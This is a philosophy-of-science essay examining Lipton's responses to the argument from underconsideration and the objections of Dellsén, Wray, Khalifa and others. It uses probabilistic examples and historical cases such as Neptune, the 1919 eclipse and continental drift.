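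Even if the probability of truth rises with every change of theory, the theories need not converge on the truth. In an invented example, the first theory has a probability of 0.10 of being true, the second 0.15, the third 0.175 and the fourth 0.1875, with each increase half the size of the one before. The probability keeps rising but never reaches 0.20. Every change of theory is truth-tropic, yet after a thousand changes the current theory is still more than four times as likely to be false as true.

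Mizrahi, in *The Argument from Underconsideration and Relative Realism*, makes a similar point about closeness to the truth. Imagine eight theories in a line, from T1 to T8, with the truth just beyond T8. Scientists who have thought of only the first four will correctly judge that T4 is the closest of them to the truth, and scientists who have thought of only the last four will correctly judge that T8 is. Neither group can tell from its tests which set it has. Mizrahi accepts this and defends what he calls relative realism, the view that scientists are justified in believing that a theory is closer to the truth than its competitors, but not that it is likely to be true. This position is consistent, but most realists would want to say more for modern chemistry than that it beats the alternatives, since T4 also beats the alternatives that the first group has considered.

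### A perfect ranker in search of the truth

A realist might object that in the first illustration scientists never get hold of the truth. So consider a second one, also invented, in which they might. In each round, scientists come up with a new batch of theories, and as long as the truth has not turned up, there is a 5% chance that the next batch contains it. Their ranking is perfect, so once somebody proposes the true theory it goes to the top and stays there. The probability that they have found it after n rounds is

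1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The probability of success passes one half at the fourteenth round, is about 0.64 after 20 rounds and reaches 0.95 after 60. In this case ranking does lead to the truth, and scientists who keep going can make their success as close to certain as they like.

This good result depends on the chance staying at 5% each round, however, and not only on the ranking. Suppose instead that the chance halves each round, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on. These chances add up to 10%, so the probability of ever finding the truth can't be more than 0.10, and it levels off at about 0.097. The scientists will therefore probably never find the truth, even though they still rank the theories perfectly.

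The general condition is easy to work out. Let p₁ be the chance of finding the truth in the first round, p₂ the chance of finding it in the second if the first has failed, and so on, and suppose that no single round is certain to succeed. The probability of never finding it is the product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

This product is zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite. Because 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, the probability of having missed the truth for n rounds is at most e raised to the power −(p₁ + … + pₙ), which approaches zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the remaining chances add up to less than one after some round, so scientists who have missed the truth until then have some chance of missing it for ever.

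The realist doesn't need scientists to stay equally inventive for ever, as long as their chances of thinking of the truth don't fall too fast. If the chances in successive rounds are 1/20, 1/21, 1/22 and so on, their sum is infinite, and the probability of having found the truth after n rounds is n/(n + 19). That is 0.51 after 20 rounds, 0.76 after 60 and 0.98 after 1,000.

Mizrahi offers some grounds for optimism by comparing scientists to chefs, who get better at making desserts through training and practice. Scientists also learn from their predecessors' mistakes and have better instruments and larger collaborations, so their chances of thinking of a true theory might even rise over time. But people can tell whether a dessert is good by tasting it, whereas scientists who can only rank theories can't check in the same way whether they are getting better at thinking of true ones. Mizrahi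 himself concedes that there is no good reason to believe they ever become good enough for their theories to be likely to be true. Their chances might instead fall, since they presumably think of the easier theories first. The truth about some remote part of nature may also require concepts that no human would ever form, in which case the chance is zero in every round.

The no-privilege premise doesn't settle which of these pictures is right. It concerns what scientists have reason to suppose, so it could hold even if they are very good at thinking of true theories. But assuming that the chances add up to infinity means assuming that a true theory will certainly turn up eventually, and anyone who accepts the premise has no reason to assume that. Reliable ranking therefore guarantees convergence on the truth only with an assumption the sceptic has not granted.

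The scientists in the second illustration also wouldn't know when they had succeeded. They would see one theory beating every new rival, but a false theory would do the same if its rivals were all worse. Newton's theory of gravity had an unbeaten run of that kind. A long run is good evidence of truth only if strong rivals would probably have turned up by now, and scientists who accept the no-privilege premise can't say how probable that was.

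### Decisions that need more than a ranking

Lipton considered a bolder use of the truth-tropic claim. Scientists want to avoid ignorance as well as error, so perhaps they are justified in believing their best theory because the alternative is to believe nothing. This puts them in much the same position as James's walker. They may have a good reason to bet on the theory, but the bet can be sensible even if they expect to lose it.

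Lipton didn't stop at the truth-tropic claim mainly because scientists often seem to need absolute evaluations, for example when they decide whether to develop their best theory or look for a better one. For decades after 1859, some astronomers searched for Vulcan. How long it made sense to keep looking depended on how likely the planet was to exist, not just on whether it was a better explanation than the others on offer. Van Fraassen partly answered this kind of example by arguing that scientists can devote their careers to a theory without believing it, since they may hope to discover its limits. Otherwise, they would have to think that Newton had wasted his life. That seems right about individual scientists, but anyone dividing a budget between developing a theory and looking for a better one still needs some idea of how likely the search is to succeed, which a ranking doesn't provide.

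Lipton's other example was a drug with serious side effects. Suppose it treats an illness that is painful but never fatal, and it kills two in every hundred patients. A doctor knows that it is more likely to work than any other drug. This would be true if it cured 60% of patients and the next best drug cured 30%, but also if it cured 0.3% and the next best cured 0.2%. She might reasonably prescribe it in the first case, but she clearly should not in the second. A ranking was enough for the walker because both of the ways she might die were equally bad. The doctor has to weigh the chance of a cure against the risk of death, so she needs to know how large that chance is.

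An empiricist could reply that the doctor can get her figure from a clinical trial without knowing whether any theory of how the drug works is true. This is a fair reply, so the example doesn't show that scientists can judge theories about unobservable things absolutely. But an empiricist who makes it accepts that evidence sometimes supports an absolute judgement. The sceptic therefore has to explain why a doctor can learn from a trial how likely the drug is to work, when a physicist can't learn from experiments how likely a theory is to be true. One explanation is that a patient either recovers or doesn't, so the doctor can't have overlooked a third possibility. Lipton thought physicists could get into the same position by comparing a theory with its denial.

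## Does comparing a theory with its denial show whether it is true?

Scientists could be sure that their list included a true theory if they thought of every possible rival and knew they had. Lipton considered this solution but thought it hopeless, even if the idea of "every possible rival" makes sense.

Lipton's own solution was to compare just two candidates, a theory and its denial. Suppose the detective on the ship has a colonel as her best suspect so far. She can compare "the colonel did it" with "the colonel didn't do it", and one of those must be true. Philosophers call such a pair contradictories. "The colonel did it" and "the widow did it" are only contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. Rival scientific theories are usually contraries, so all of them may be false (a "bad lot"), but a theory and its denial can't both be false.

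According to the ranking premise, if a truth is on the list, it will probably be ranked first. So whenever scientists rank a theory above its denial, the theory is probably true, and they have reached an absolute judgement from a single comparison. Lipton listed other pairs that would also work: something causes a phenomenon or it doesn't, an entity with certain properties exists or it doesn't, and a theory's probability is above one half or it isn't. The doctor who knew only that her drug was more likely to work than any other could compare "this drug cures most patients" with its denial.

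### From rivals to denials

A sceptic might reply that scientists can reliably rank contraries but not contradictories. Lipton answered that scientists do compare the existence of things with their non-existence, so the sceptic owes a reason for trusting one kind of comparison and not the other. He also doubted that the restriction was coherent, since a ranking of contraries seems to bring a ranking of contradictories with it. He put the argument in letters, but the case of Uranus can fill them in:

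- T1: a planet beyond Uranus is pulling it off course.
- Not-T1: no planet beyond Uranus is pulling it off course.
- T2: Newton's law of gravity fails at great distances from the Sun, and no planet beyond Uranus is pulling it off course.
- T3: a planet beyond Uranus is pulling it off course, and it lies within a degree of the position that Le Verrier calculated.

T2 is a contrary of T1, and it entails not-T1. A statement can't be more probable than something it entails. So if astronomers find that T2 is more probable than T1, they know that not-T1 is too:

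P(T1) < P(T2) ≤ P(not-T1).

T3 works in the opposite direction. It is a contrary of not-T1, and it entails T1. If it is more probable than not-T1, then T1 must be as well:

P(not-T1) < P(T3) ≤ P(T1).

The probabilities of T1 and not-T1 add up to 1, so the probability of T1 is below one half in the first case and above it in the second. In September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the place Le Verrier had indicated. From then on T3 was far more probable than not-T1, and astronomers didn't need to list every other explanation for the path of Uranus.

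The sceptic could instead allow scientists to rank contradictories but insist that they would learn very little from it. Usually only one of the pair is an interesting claim. Lipton's example was the claim that all planets move in ellipses, whose denial says only that some don't. According to this sceptic, the boring claim nearly always wins, so scientists are almost never entitled to believe an interesting one. (In this example the boring claim is in fact true.)

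Lipton thought this made the argument from underconsideration much less interesting. The original argument was supposed to show that scientists lack good reason to believe their best theory even when it is true. The new one would show only that they are unlikely to think of interesting truths, and it no longer matters whether their judgements are comparative. It also faces a dilemma, because scientists often rank an interesting claim above its denial, as they did with Neptune. If their rankings are reliable, they have thought of some interesting truths. If not, the sceptic has withdrawn the concession that scientists rank theories reliably, which made the argument different from Hume's.

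A sceptic can weaken the dilemma by saying that scientists rank specific rivals reliably but are much worse at ranking a theory against its denial. In 1850 almost any physicist would have correctly ranked Newton's law of gravity above every rival then on offer. The same physicist would have been wrong to rank the law above its denial, because the denial also covers Einstein's theory, which nobody had thought of.

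### A denial explains nothing

Dellsén objects that the comparison makes no sense as an inference to the best explanation. In an example he takes from Jonathan Weisberg's *Locating IBE in the Bayesian Framework* (2009), someone comes home to find the front door open, the lock broken, the furniture overturned and their valuables gone. The obvious explanation is a burglary. The denial is only that nobody broke in, stole things and made a mess, which doesn't explain the broken lock or anything else. If the two can be compared as explanations at all, burglary is automatically the better one.

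Any other hypothesis that explained the scene would also beat its own denial. If the method supported the burglary, it would also support the hypothesis that the householder's brother staged the scene as a joke, although at most one of them happened. The sceptic had said that a theory's denial nearly always wins, but it almost never can when scientists compare claims by how well they explain.

Lipton's defenders might say that the denial explains whatever its more specific versions, such as the brother's joke, explain. Dellsén replies that somebody would first have to think of those versions, and the bad-lot objection is that scientists often haven't.

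Adding a denial to a longer list runs into the same trouble. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Igor Douven imagines scientists adding "none of these" to their list of explanations, which guarantees that the list contains a truth. But suppose the explanations are Einstein's special theory of relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which makes the same predictions but posits an aether, a medium filling all of space. "Neither of these is true" would rank very low as an explanation, if at all, because it makes no definite predictions. A theory nobody has formulated may explain the evidence better than either, but scientists can't tell that from the label "neither".

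The derivation with T1, T2 and T3 was meant to avoid direct comparison with a denial. Dellsén identifies the rule behind it and calls it Lipton's Principle: if X should rank ahead of Y, and X entails that Y is false, then not-Y should also rank ahead of Y. He is willing to grant the rule but argues that it doesn't help. Lipton needs a method that works for any theory, since he claims comparative judgement in general collapses into absolute judgement.

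The T2 route applies only when a rival has already beaten the theory. Dellsén imagines a detective who worries that her leading suspect is just the best of a bad lot. She finds someone who fits the clues better, and by Lipton's Principle she can now say that the first suspect is probably innocent. But she is no longer interested in the first suspect, and she has the same worry about the new one.

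The T3 route does apply to a leading theory, but it requires scientists to compare T3 with the bare denial of T1. Since T3 entails T1, it amounts to T1 plus a further claim. In the burglary case, T3 might be that someone broke in at three o'clock. If nobody can compare "someone broke in" with "nobody broke in" as explanations, adding a time to the first doesn't make the comparison easier. I think this criticism is right, and it also applies to comparisons of probability. T3 can't be more probable than T1, so anyone able to see that T3 is more probable than not-T1 could have reached the same verdict on T1 without T3.

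### Two other objections

K. Brad Wray argues in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti‐realism* that collapsing the distinction between relative and absolute judgement has drawbacks. As Dellsén explains the objection, Wray takes Lipton to rely on the fact that any two contraries disagree about some particular claim. For instance, Einstein's theory entails that starlight grazing the Sun bends by more than one second of arc, and the Newtonian calculation entails that it doesn't. The eclipse measurements may settle that claim, but they don't show that Einstein's theory "in all its details is likely true".

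Dellsén thinks that this misreads Lipton, who wanted to rank T1 itself against not-T1 and put no limit on what T1 could be. Dellsén is right about Lipton's aim, but Wray's complaint still applies to what the method can show. Lipton's simplest illustration used the contraries "P and Q" and "not-P". If "P and Q" is more probable than "not-P", then so is P, but Q might still be false. The T3 route always has this limitation, because the theory that ranks higher is more detailed than the one shown to be probable. To show in this way that Einstein's theory is probably true in all its details, physicists would need an even more detailed theory and would have to show that it was more probable than the denial of Einstein's.

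Kareem Khalifa objected in 2010 that Lipton's method would make scientists contradict themselves. Suppose T2 ranks above T1, so not-T1 does too. Now add another rival that ranks below T1, such as the theory that a thin gas between the planets is slowing Uranus down. This rival also entails not-T1, and Khalifa inferred that T1 must rank above not-T1 as well as below it. Dellsén answers that nothing in Lipton's Principle allows that last step. A theory can be more probable than one of the ways it could be false without being more probable than all of them together. For example, suppose T2 has a probability of 0.4, T1 0.3, the gas theory 0.2 and everything else 0.1. T1 is then more probable than the gas theory, but not-T1 has a probability of 0.7.

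### Ranking by probability

Lipton's ranking premise is about how likely theories are to be true, not how well they explain, and his argument is stronger when the two are kept separate. Nevin Climenhaga's *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent* (2017) gives an example that shows how much they can differ. Someone flips a coin twice to choose an urn. If the first flip lands heads, the second selects either an urn with four white balls or an urn with four black ones. If the first lands tails, the second selects either an urn with two black and two white balls or an urn with three black and one white. A player then draws a black ball from the chosen urn.

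Several proposed measures of explanatory power imply that the better explanation is the one that makes the evidence more probable. On these measures, the all-black urn explains a black ball better than tails does, because it makes a black ball certain, whereas tails gives it a probability of 5/8. The all-black urn also entails that the coin landed heads, so Lipton's Principle implies that heads is a better explanation than tails. But heads is a worse explanation, because it gives a black ball a probability of only 1/2. The principle therefore fails for explanatory power, at least on these measures.

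It doesn't fail for probability. After the draw, the all-black urn has a probability of 4/9 and tails has 5/9, so the all-black urn never ranks ahead of tails. Climenhaga designed the case to show that the same evidence can lead IBE to contradictory conclusions, but it is also a plausible case in which a hypothesis and its denial both explain the evidence, which Dellsén said he couldn't think of. Tails is the denial of heads, and either could account for a black ball because the rules of the game specify exactly what each result would lead to. Scientists who deny a theory seldom have such an exact account of what its denial would lead to.

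Ranking by probability also removes the oddity in the burglary case. "Nobody broke in" can have a probability without explaining the broken lock, and most people would judge it very improbable. Lipton's difficulty is explaining how scientists make such judgements. He held that they estimate how likely an explanation is partly from how lovely it is, and a bare denial has no loveliness. They might reason that the burglary explains the scene so well that any alternative is unlikely, but then they are already judging an explanation absolutely, which is the ability the argument was supposed to derive. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds Lipton's replies to van Fraassen unconvincing and prefers to say that comparing an explanation with its rivals isn't what justifies believing it.

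The sceptic can now also give the reason Lipton asked for. Suppose that astronomers in 1919 had tried to compare Einstein's theory with its denial. The denial covers the Newtonian view and every other theory incompatible with Einstein's, including theories nobody had formulated, some of which would predict the same bending of starlight. To tell whether the denial was more probable, the astronomers would have had to judge how likely it was that one of those unknown theories was true. According to the no-privilege premise, scientists can't judge this. A sceptic who accepts that premise should therefore refuse any comparison with a bare denial, whether the other side is T1 or T3, but allow comparisons between specific theories such as T1 and T2. That restriction is coherent, and it leaves Lipton only the T2 route, which can show that the losing theory is probably false but not that the winner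 is probably true.

Some comparisons with a denial are still easy. Once Galle had seen Neptune, and seen the next night that it had moved against the stars, any remaining alternatives were far-fetched. Semmelweis's claim that the students were infecting the patients was similar. Lipton was right that scientists sometimes judge a claim absolutely, and a sceptic who says they only ever make comparative judgements is wrong. But his argument doesn't show that they can judge a whole theory of gravity absolutely. Even with Neptune, astronomers could dismiss the alternatives only because they already trusted their telescope, their star chart and their theory of how planets move. Lipton's other argument against the sceptic starts from this dependence on what scientists already accept.

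## Must reliable judges of theories already hold mostly true ones?

The astronomers who photographed the solar eclipse of 1919 obtained three sets of results. Two gave deflections of 1.98 and 1.61 seconds of arc, fairly close to Einstein's prediction of 1.75. The third gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure. The astronomers gave it little weight because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror and blurred the images. They were probably right, since a remeasurement of those plates in 1979 gave 1.55. But they could not have reached that verdict from the plates alone, so their ranking of Einstein's theory above the Newtonian one depended partly on what they already believed about mirrors, heat and telescopes.

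Theories that scientists already accept when they test a new one are called background theories. Lipton held that they affect how scientists understand their instruments, how they describe the data, how plausible the new theory seems beforehand, and what the data show about it. Philosophers on all sides agree on this, and critics of realism often stress it, because it suggests that scientists never compare a theory with the bare facts. Lipton used it against the argument from underconsideration. His objection from the background runs as follows:

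1. Scientists rank new theories with the help of background theories.
2. Background theories that were mostly far from the truth would distort the ranking. Scientists would sometimes put an improbable theory ahead of a probable one, and might regularly put false theories ahead of true ones.
3. So scientists who rank theories reliably must have background theories that are mostly near the truth.
4. Those background theories came out on top in earlier rankings, and the winners of today's rankings will be part of tomorrow's background.
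5. The winner of a ranking can be near the truth only if one of the candidates was. So scientists who rank reliably must regularly think of theories that are near the truth.

The sceptic had said that scientists rank theories reliably but have no reason to think they are good at coming up with true ones. These claims don't yet contradict each other, because scientists might be good at this without having any reason to believe it. But Lipton pointed out that the sceptic also grants that scientists know they rank reliably. Scientists can then work through the argument and learn that their background theories are probably near the truth. In doing so they judge some theories absolutely, which the sceptic said they could never do.

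People often recognise a right answer that they would never have found. In Plato's *Meno*, a slave boy fails to work out how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one, but he sees that Socrates is right to build it on the diagonal. He judges this answer by counting triangles, which he could already do. Scientists likewise judge new theories using theories that somebody had to invent. Lipton thought cases like the boy's made it tempting to suppose that scientists could be excellent judges of theories and hopeless at inventing them, but they show only that this can happen with a single problem.

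Lipton credited the philosopher Richard Boyd with emphasising the role of background theories. In *Realism, Approximate Truth, and Philosophical Method*, Boyd notes that scientists routinely change how they measure something because of a new theory, and that the changes usually help. He argues that this would be hard to explain unless the theories were approximately true. Boyd starts from science's success at predicting what we observe, which most of his opponents accept, but he needs an inference to the best explanation to get from that success to the truth of theories. Iranzo thinks Lipton's argument follows the same pattern but starts from success at ranking theories. Anyone can check whether a prediction comes true, but nobody can check directly whether scientists have ranked the truer of two theories about atoms higher, so Lipton could start from success at ranking only because the sceptic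 had granted it.

### Two isolated communities

The sceptic had granted that scientists rank theories with complete reliability, which is more than realists should want. Such reliability would require all of the scientists' background theories to be true, and those theories have changed too often for that to be credible. Lipton concluded that realists must expect scientists to make mistakes about how well the evidence supports a theory, as well as about theories and data. So perhaps the sceptic should say that scientists are only moderately good at ranking theories, and that this is compatible with holding theories that are nowhere near the truth.

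Lipton replied with a thought experiment. Two isolated scientific communities have been equally good at ranking theories, but one was lucky enough to think of true theories and the other thought only of wildly false ones. If a community's reliability depended only on how well it had ranked theories before, the two would now be equally good at judging a new theory. Lipton thought this was clearly wrong, because scientists' reliability also depends on what their background theories claim.

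Suppose the lucky community believes that microbes cause disease and the unlucky one believes that bad air does. Both examine London's cholera deaths from 1848 and 1849. The statistician William Farr found that the death rate fell steadily with height above the Thames, and he took this to support the theory of bad air because he expected the bad air to be thickest by the river. The lucky community would want to know where each district got its drinking water. The unlucky one may reason just as carefully, but it will probably rank "cholera spreads through water" too low.

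A simple calculation shows how quickly a poor background could damage a ranking. Suppose that scientists are comparing two theories and that the result depends on five independent background assumptions. If all five are close enough to the truth, the scientists get the ranking right, and otherwise they do no better than tossing a coin. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being close enough, the probability of a correct ranking is

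0.9⁵ + ½(1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.80.

If each background assumption has a 50% chance of being true, the scientists will be right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. So even moderate reliability can require background assumptions that are very likely to be true. But if the result depended on only one assumption, a 60% chance of its being true would be enough to make the scientists right 80% of the time. Lipton was right that reliability still requires some truth in the background when the standard is lowered, but how much it requires depends on how many background assumptions matter.

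His thought experiment also has an awkward consequence. Members of the unlucky community could read Lipton's paper, reflect on how carefully they rank theories, and wrongly conclude that their background must be mostly true. They could not discover the mistake from the paper. Lipton's argument helps only scientists who rank theories reliably and have some reason to think they do.

### Reliable at what?

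Dellsén argues that Lipton's argument uses "reliable" in two senses, since scientists can rank theories by the evidence or by closeness to the truth. A sceptic can grant that scientists follow their evidence, because they could do so perfectly and still have a radically false background. In this sense Lipton's two communities could be equally reliable. Ranking by closeness to the truth probably does require a good background, but Dellsén thinks nobody should grant that scientists can do it, because they would need "some sort of direct apprehension" of how close each theory is to the truth. So neither sense makes both the sceptic's concession and the claim that reliability requires a good background plausible.

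His example is the geologists who arguably followed the evidence when they rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift. The evidence came to favor drift only in the 1950s and 1960s, partly because new technology let scientists study the ocean floor. To be reliable in the sense that requires truth, the earlier geologists would have had to prefer drift when their evidence was against it.

This example doesn't show what Dellsén needs it to show. By his own definition, reliable scientists *generally* rank the truer theory higher, so they can get some cases wrong. A weather forecaster can't observe tomorrow's weather, but if her pressure readings and computer models mislead her only one day in ten, she is right on the other nine. Similarly, scientists could rank theories purely by the evidence, without apprehending the truth directly, and still usually be right, provided that their evidence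 isn't usually misleading.

The drift case even supports Lipton's claim that false background beliefs skew rankings. Many careful geologists and physicists ranked the theories in the wrong order because they believed that the sea floor was too strong for continents to plough through and didn't suspect that the floor itself moves. Wegener made matters worse by claiming that Greenland was moving west by many metres a year, when continents move by only a few centimetres.

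Even so, Dellsén is right that the sceptic needn't concede reliability in this stronger sense. We can check the forecaster's record against the weather, but we have no similar check on theories about unobservable things. The sceptic in Lipton's paper grants that if anyone has thought of the true theory, it will probably rank first, which is a claim about truth. Lipton said this was more than any sensible realist would claim, and he was only taking the sceptic at their word. But van Fraassen described the comparison of theories only as weighing them in the light of the evidence, which sounds like the weaker concession. Lipton therefore refuted a sceptic who grants that scientists would probably recognise the truth if somebody proposed it, but not one who grants only that they weigh their evidence properly.

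But that more cautious sceptic isn't entirely safe, because background theories affect what the evidence supports. Suppose that if a background theory B is true, the new theory T1 has a probability of 0.4 and its rival T2 has 0.1. If scientists are 90% sure of B, they can rank T1 first without knowing how the two theories compare if B is false. T1 gains a lead of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 from the cases where B is true, and T2 can't make up more than 0.1 in the others. If scientists give B a probability of only 0.3, T1's lead from the cases where B is true is 0.09, and T2 might make up as much as 0.7 in the others. They then can't justifiably rank T1 first unless they know how the two theories compare if B is false.

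So scientists who properly rely on a background theory to rank other theories will often need good reason to think that the background theory is probably true. This is a version of Lipton's argument about reasons for belief, and it doesn't depend on the ambiguity that Dellsén found. The sceptic could reply that some rankings may be the same whatever the background theory, and that scientists could make all the others conditional, saying only that T1 is likelier than T2 if background theory B is true. But scientists who can make only conditional rankings can't say which theory is likelier to be true, which the original sceptic allowed them to do.

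### Must the background be true, or only adequate?

Wray argues in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti‐realism* that the contradiction disappears once we understand what an anti-realist means by calling scientists reliable. In a passage quoted in Park's *Scientific Antirealists Have Set Fire to Their Own Houses* (2017), he says that all scientists strictly know about their background theories is that "they save the phenomena" and are better than the theories they beat. A theory saves the phenomena if it is empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. Scientists could use a false but empirically adequate background to test which of two new theories predicts more accurately.

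This point has some merit. Navigators who find their position by the stars treat the sky as a sphere that turns around the Earth once a day. No such sphere exists, but they can still work out where the ship is and tell which of two charts is more accurate. In a review of Wray's 2018 book *Resisting Scientific Realism*, Ruhmkorff describes the anti-realist's concession in similar terms, as the claim that scientists can reliably tell which of the available theories has most of the virtues of a good theory, such as fitting the data and being simple. Ruhmkorff considers Wray's reply a serious challenge to Lipton.

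Wray's position is consistent, but if he concedes only that scientists can judge how well theories predict, the possibility of a bad lot adds little to his argument. The argument from underconsideration was supposed to show that scientists who would recognise the truth still can't trust their best theory, because the truth may not be among their candidates. Scientists who can judge only how well theories predict might not recognise the truth even if it were on the list. Lorentz's theory and Einstein's special theory of relativity make the same predictions, so such scientists would have no reliable way of choosing between them, and a longer list wouldn't help. Their inability to judge claims about unobservable things prevents them from believing their best theory, even if they have considered every candidate.

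Ruhmkorff reports that Wray also argues that even if a theory's virtues do indicate truth, they show only that it is likelier to be true than its competitors, not that it is likely to be true. That is correct, but Lipton would ask how scientists' judgements of virtue could be a reliable sign of truth if their other beliefs were mostly false.

Wray's account of the background also gives scientists a kind of privilege. Park points out that "they save the phenomena" is an absolute judgement, since an empirically adequate theory has to be right about future observations too. If scientists need an adequate background to rank theories by how well they predict, then by Lipton's argument they must regularly think of adequate theories. Psillos had made a similar point in 1997. Wray answered that constructive empiricists say only that science *aims* at adequate theories, not that it has any. Park seems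 right to reply that this doesn't fit what Wray says about background theories. Still, being good at thinking of adequate theories is a lesser privilege than being good at thinking of true ones. Lipton suspected that scientists couldn't judge adequacy reliably unless their background was true, but acknowledged that he hadn't argued for this.

Khalifa objected that scientists can tell which theory is simpler, or which explains a wider range of phenomena, even if their background theories are false. They often can, but this would make them reliable judges of truth only if the simpler or broader theory were usually the truer one, and a sceptic won't grant that. Khalifa also argued, in Park's summary, that Einstein could not have developed relativity if he had used classical mechanics as a background theory, so a theory can serve as background without being true. But Lipton claimed only that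 most background theories must be near the truth. Einstein kept much of existing physics, including Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. And classical mechanics is so accurate at everyday speeds that physicists could still use it to design the instruments with which they tested relativity.

Boyd describes the closeness of Newtonian mechanics to the truth in much the same way. It is numerically accurate for bodies that move slowly compared with light, but badly wrong about space and time. He also raises the obvious objection that any consistent theory is approximately true in some respect. In 1824, for instance, Sadi Carnot showed that an engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works. He was right, although his argument relied on the caloric theory of heat. A realist can say that Carnot's background was right in the respects that mattered,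 since heat does flow from hot things to cold ones and can do work on the way. But if realists decide which respects mattered only after seeing which results were right, nothing could count against the claim that reliable scientists need a background near the truth. Boyd thinks this is one instance of a general, solvable problem about how to fill in the details of explanations. Lipton's argument needs some solution of this kind, because his claim is about being near the truth, which his paper doesn't define.

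### Where did the background come from?

On Lipton's argument, scientists who rank theories reliably today need a good background, which earlier scientists chose by ranking reliably, and those scientists needed a good background too. Eventually we reach people who had no scientific theories. Iranzo uses this regress against Psillos's related defence of realism. Wherever we stop, we can ask what reason there is to think that the theories available then were a good lot. The regress applies to Lipton as well. Either people began with some true beliefs that they had not reached by ranking theories, or they got from a mostly false background to a mostly true one.

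A realist will probably say that scientists began with ordinary perception and improved gradually. People can roughly tell hot from cold by touch, so the makers of the first thermometers could check their instruments against it. People later used thermometers to find where touch goes wrong, as when a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Boyd describes science as a whole in this way, with approximately true theories leading to better measurements, which lead to better theories.

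This answers the regress, but it weakens the objection from the background. If people who knew almost nothing about heat could rank some claims about it well enough to learn more, then useful ranking doesn't require a background that is mostly near the truth about the subject. A realist could plausibly reply that such people needed only a few true beliefs at first and more as their questions became harder, but this makes the argument a matter of degree. It is also much easier to see how touch could start an inquiry into temperature than how perception could start one into electron spin, which has no familiar counterpart.

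There is another gap when the background comes from a different field. Neuroscientists who study consciousness use MRI scanners, which physicists understand extremely well, so an important part of the neuroscientists' background is surely near the truth. But this gives us no reason to think that anyone has come up with the right theory of consciousness. Lipton could reply that neuroscientists need more than physics to rank theories of consciousness reliably. They also need to know, for instance, which kinds of brain activity or behaviour show that somebody is conscious. This is a fair answer, but it means that we can't use the success of physics to show that neuroscientists are privileged. We would first have to establish that they are good at ranking theories in their own field.

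Even in a successful field, privilege does not guarantee that the next theory will be true. In 1859 astronomers had excellent background theories. Newton's theory accounts for all but about 43 of the roughly 574 seconds of arc by which Mercury's orbit turns each century. Yet every explanation astronomers had for the remainder was false. Lipton accepted that scientists sometimes fail to think of anything even approximately right. He denied only that they could always fail and still be reliable judges. This is much less reassuring about whether to believe a particular new theory than about whether science as a whole is hopeless.

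Dellsén asks instead whether scientists acquired their background theories through inference to the best explanation at all. Van Fraassen thinks that IBE is largely a philosophers' invention, and someone who agrees with him can accept that background theories are mostly true but deny that IBE produced them. This matters for a defence of IBE, but it matters less to the argument from underconsideration, because Lipton's steps mention only generating and ranking theories and don't say that scientists rank them by how well they explain. If scientists established the background by some method that shows directly how probable a theory is, they can make absolute judgements, and the sceptic was wrong to say that testing yields only comparisons. So Dellsén's point protects van Fraassen's criticism of IBE but undermines the wider scepticism that Lipton was attacking.

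### Taking back the concession

Lipton's argument shows at most that scientists can't rank theories reliably unless they are also good at thinking of theories near the truth. He accepted the sceptic's claim that they rank reliably and concluded that they have this ability. A sceptic can argue with equally valid logic that scientists lack the ability and therefore don't rank reliably.

Lipton thought that a sceptic who denied that scientists can rank theories reliably would be back to Hume's scepticism about induction, but that isn't so if the sceptic has a specific reason for the denial. Hudson (2019), in another review titled *Resisting Scientific Realism*, identifies Wray's reason as the pessimistic induction, which argues that because many successful past theories turned out to be false, today's may be false too. Someone who argues this way is using induction, so they can't be rejecting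 all of it. But they lose the most attractive feature of the original argument, which was that it seemed to work even if scientists were superb judges of theories. They now have to show that scientists are poor judges, and their case is only as good as their reading of the history of science.

If the sceptic does stand by the concession, Iranzo doubts that realists gain much from it. Scientists usually compare only two or three theories, so by guessing they could often put the best one first, with a chance of one half for two theories and one third for three. Nearly correct rankings may not be good enough either. If the correct order of four theories is H1, H2, H3, H4, then ranking them H2, H1, H3, H4 is only one mistake, but it leads scientists to accept H2, which may be far worse than H1.

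Iranzo recognises that luck can't explain a long record of success. If scientists guessed between two theories on 20 separate occasions, their chance of being right at least 16 times would be about 0.6%. A high success rate over many rankings would therefore need another explanation, and background theories near the truth would be a good one. But Iranzo objects that this supports only what he calls "blind realism", a vague presumption in favour of science as a whole. We could presume that most accepted theories are near the truth, but we wouldn't know which ones.

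This is a fair description of the argument as Lipton gave it, though a realist can improve on it a little. Scientists use some background theories in far more rankings than others. They have relied on the theory of lenses in almost every observation made with a telescope or an optical microscope, so if their rankings in astronomy and biology are mostly right, it would be surprising if that theory were badly wrong. They have hardly used a theory that was first ranked best last year to rank anything else. If scientists do rank theories reliably, that is a much stronger reason to believe the theory of lenses than to believe the newer theory.

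## Does the same reply answer underdetermination?

Lipton thought, with some hesitation, that the same reply answers underdetermination. His objection from the background holds that scientists who rank theories reliably must already have background theories that are mostly near the truth. He aimed it at the serious version of underdetermination, in which every theory has a rival that the evidence supports equally well, rather than at the truism that data never entail a theory. He called the serious version the argument from inductive ties.

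Someone who argues this way can still grant that scientists are skilled at ranking theories. They may always put well-supported theories above badly supported ones and only be unable to separate the few at the top, which Lipton called coarse ranking. A kitchen scale that reads in ten-gram steps is coarse in the same way. It gives the same reading for bags of 497 and 503 grams but, unlike a faulty scale, never shows the lighter of two bags as the heavier. Lipton similarly distinguished coarse ranking, which leaves scientists partly ignorant, from unreliable ranking, which makes them sometimes wrong.

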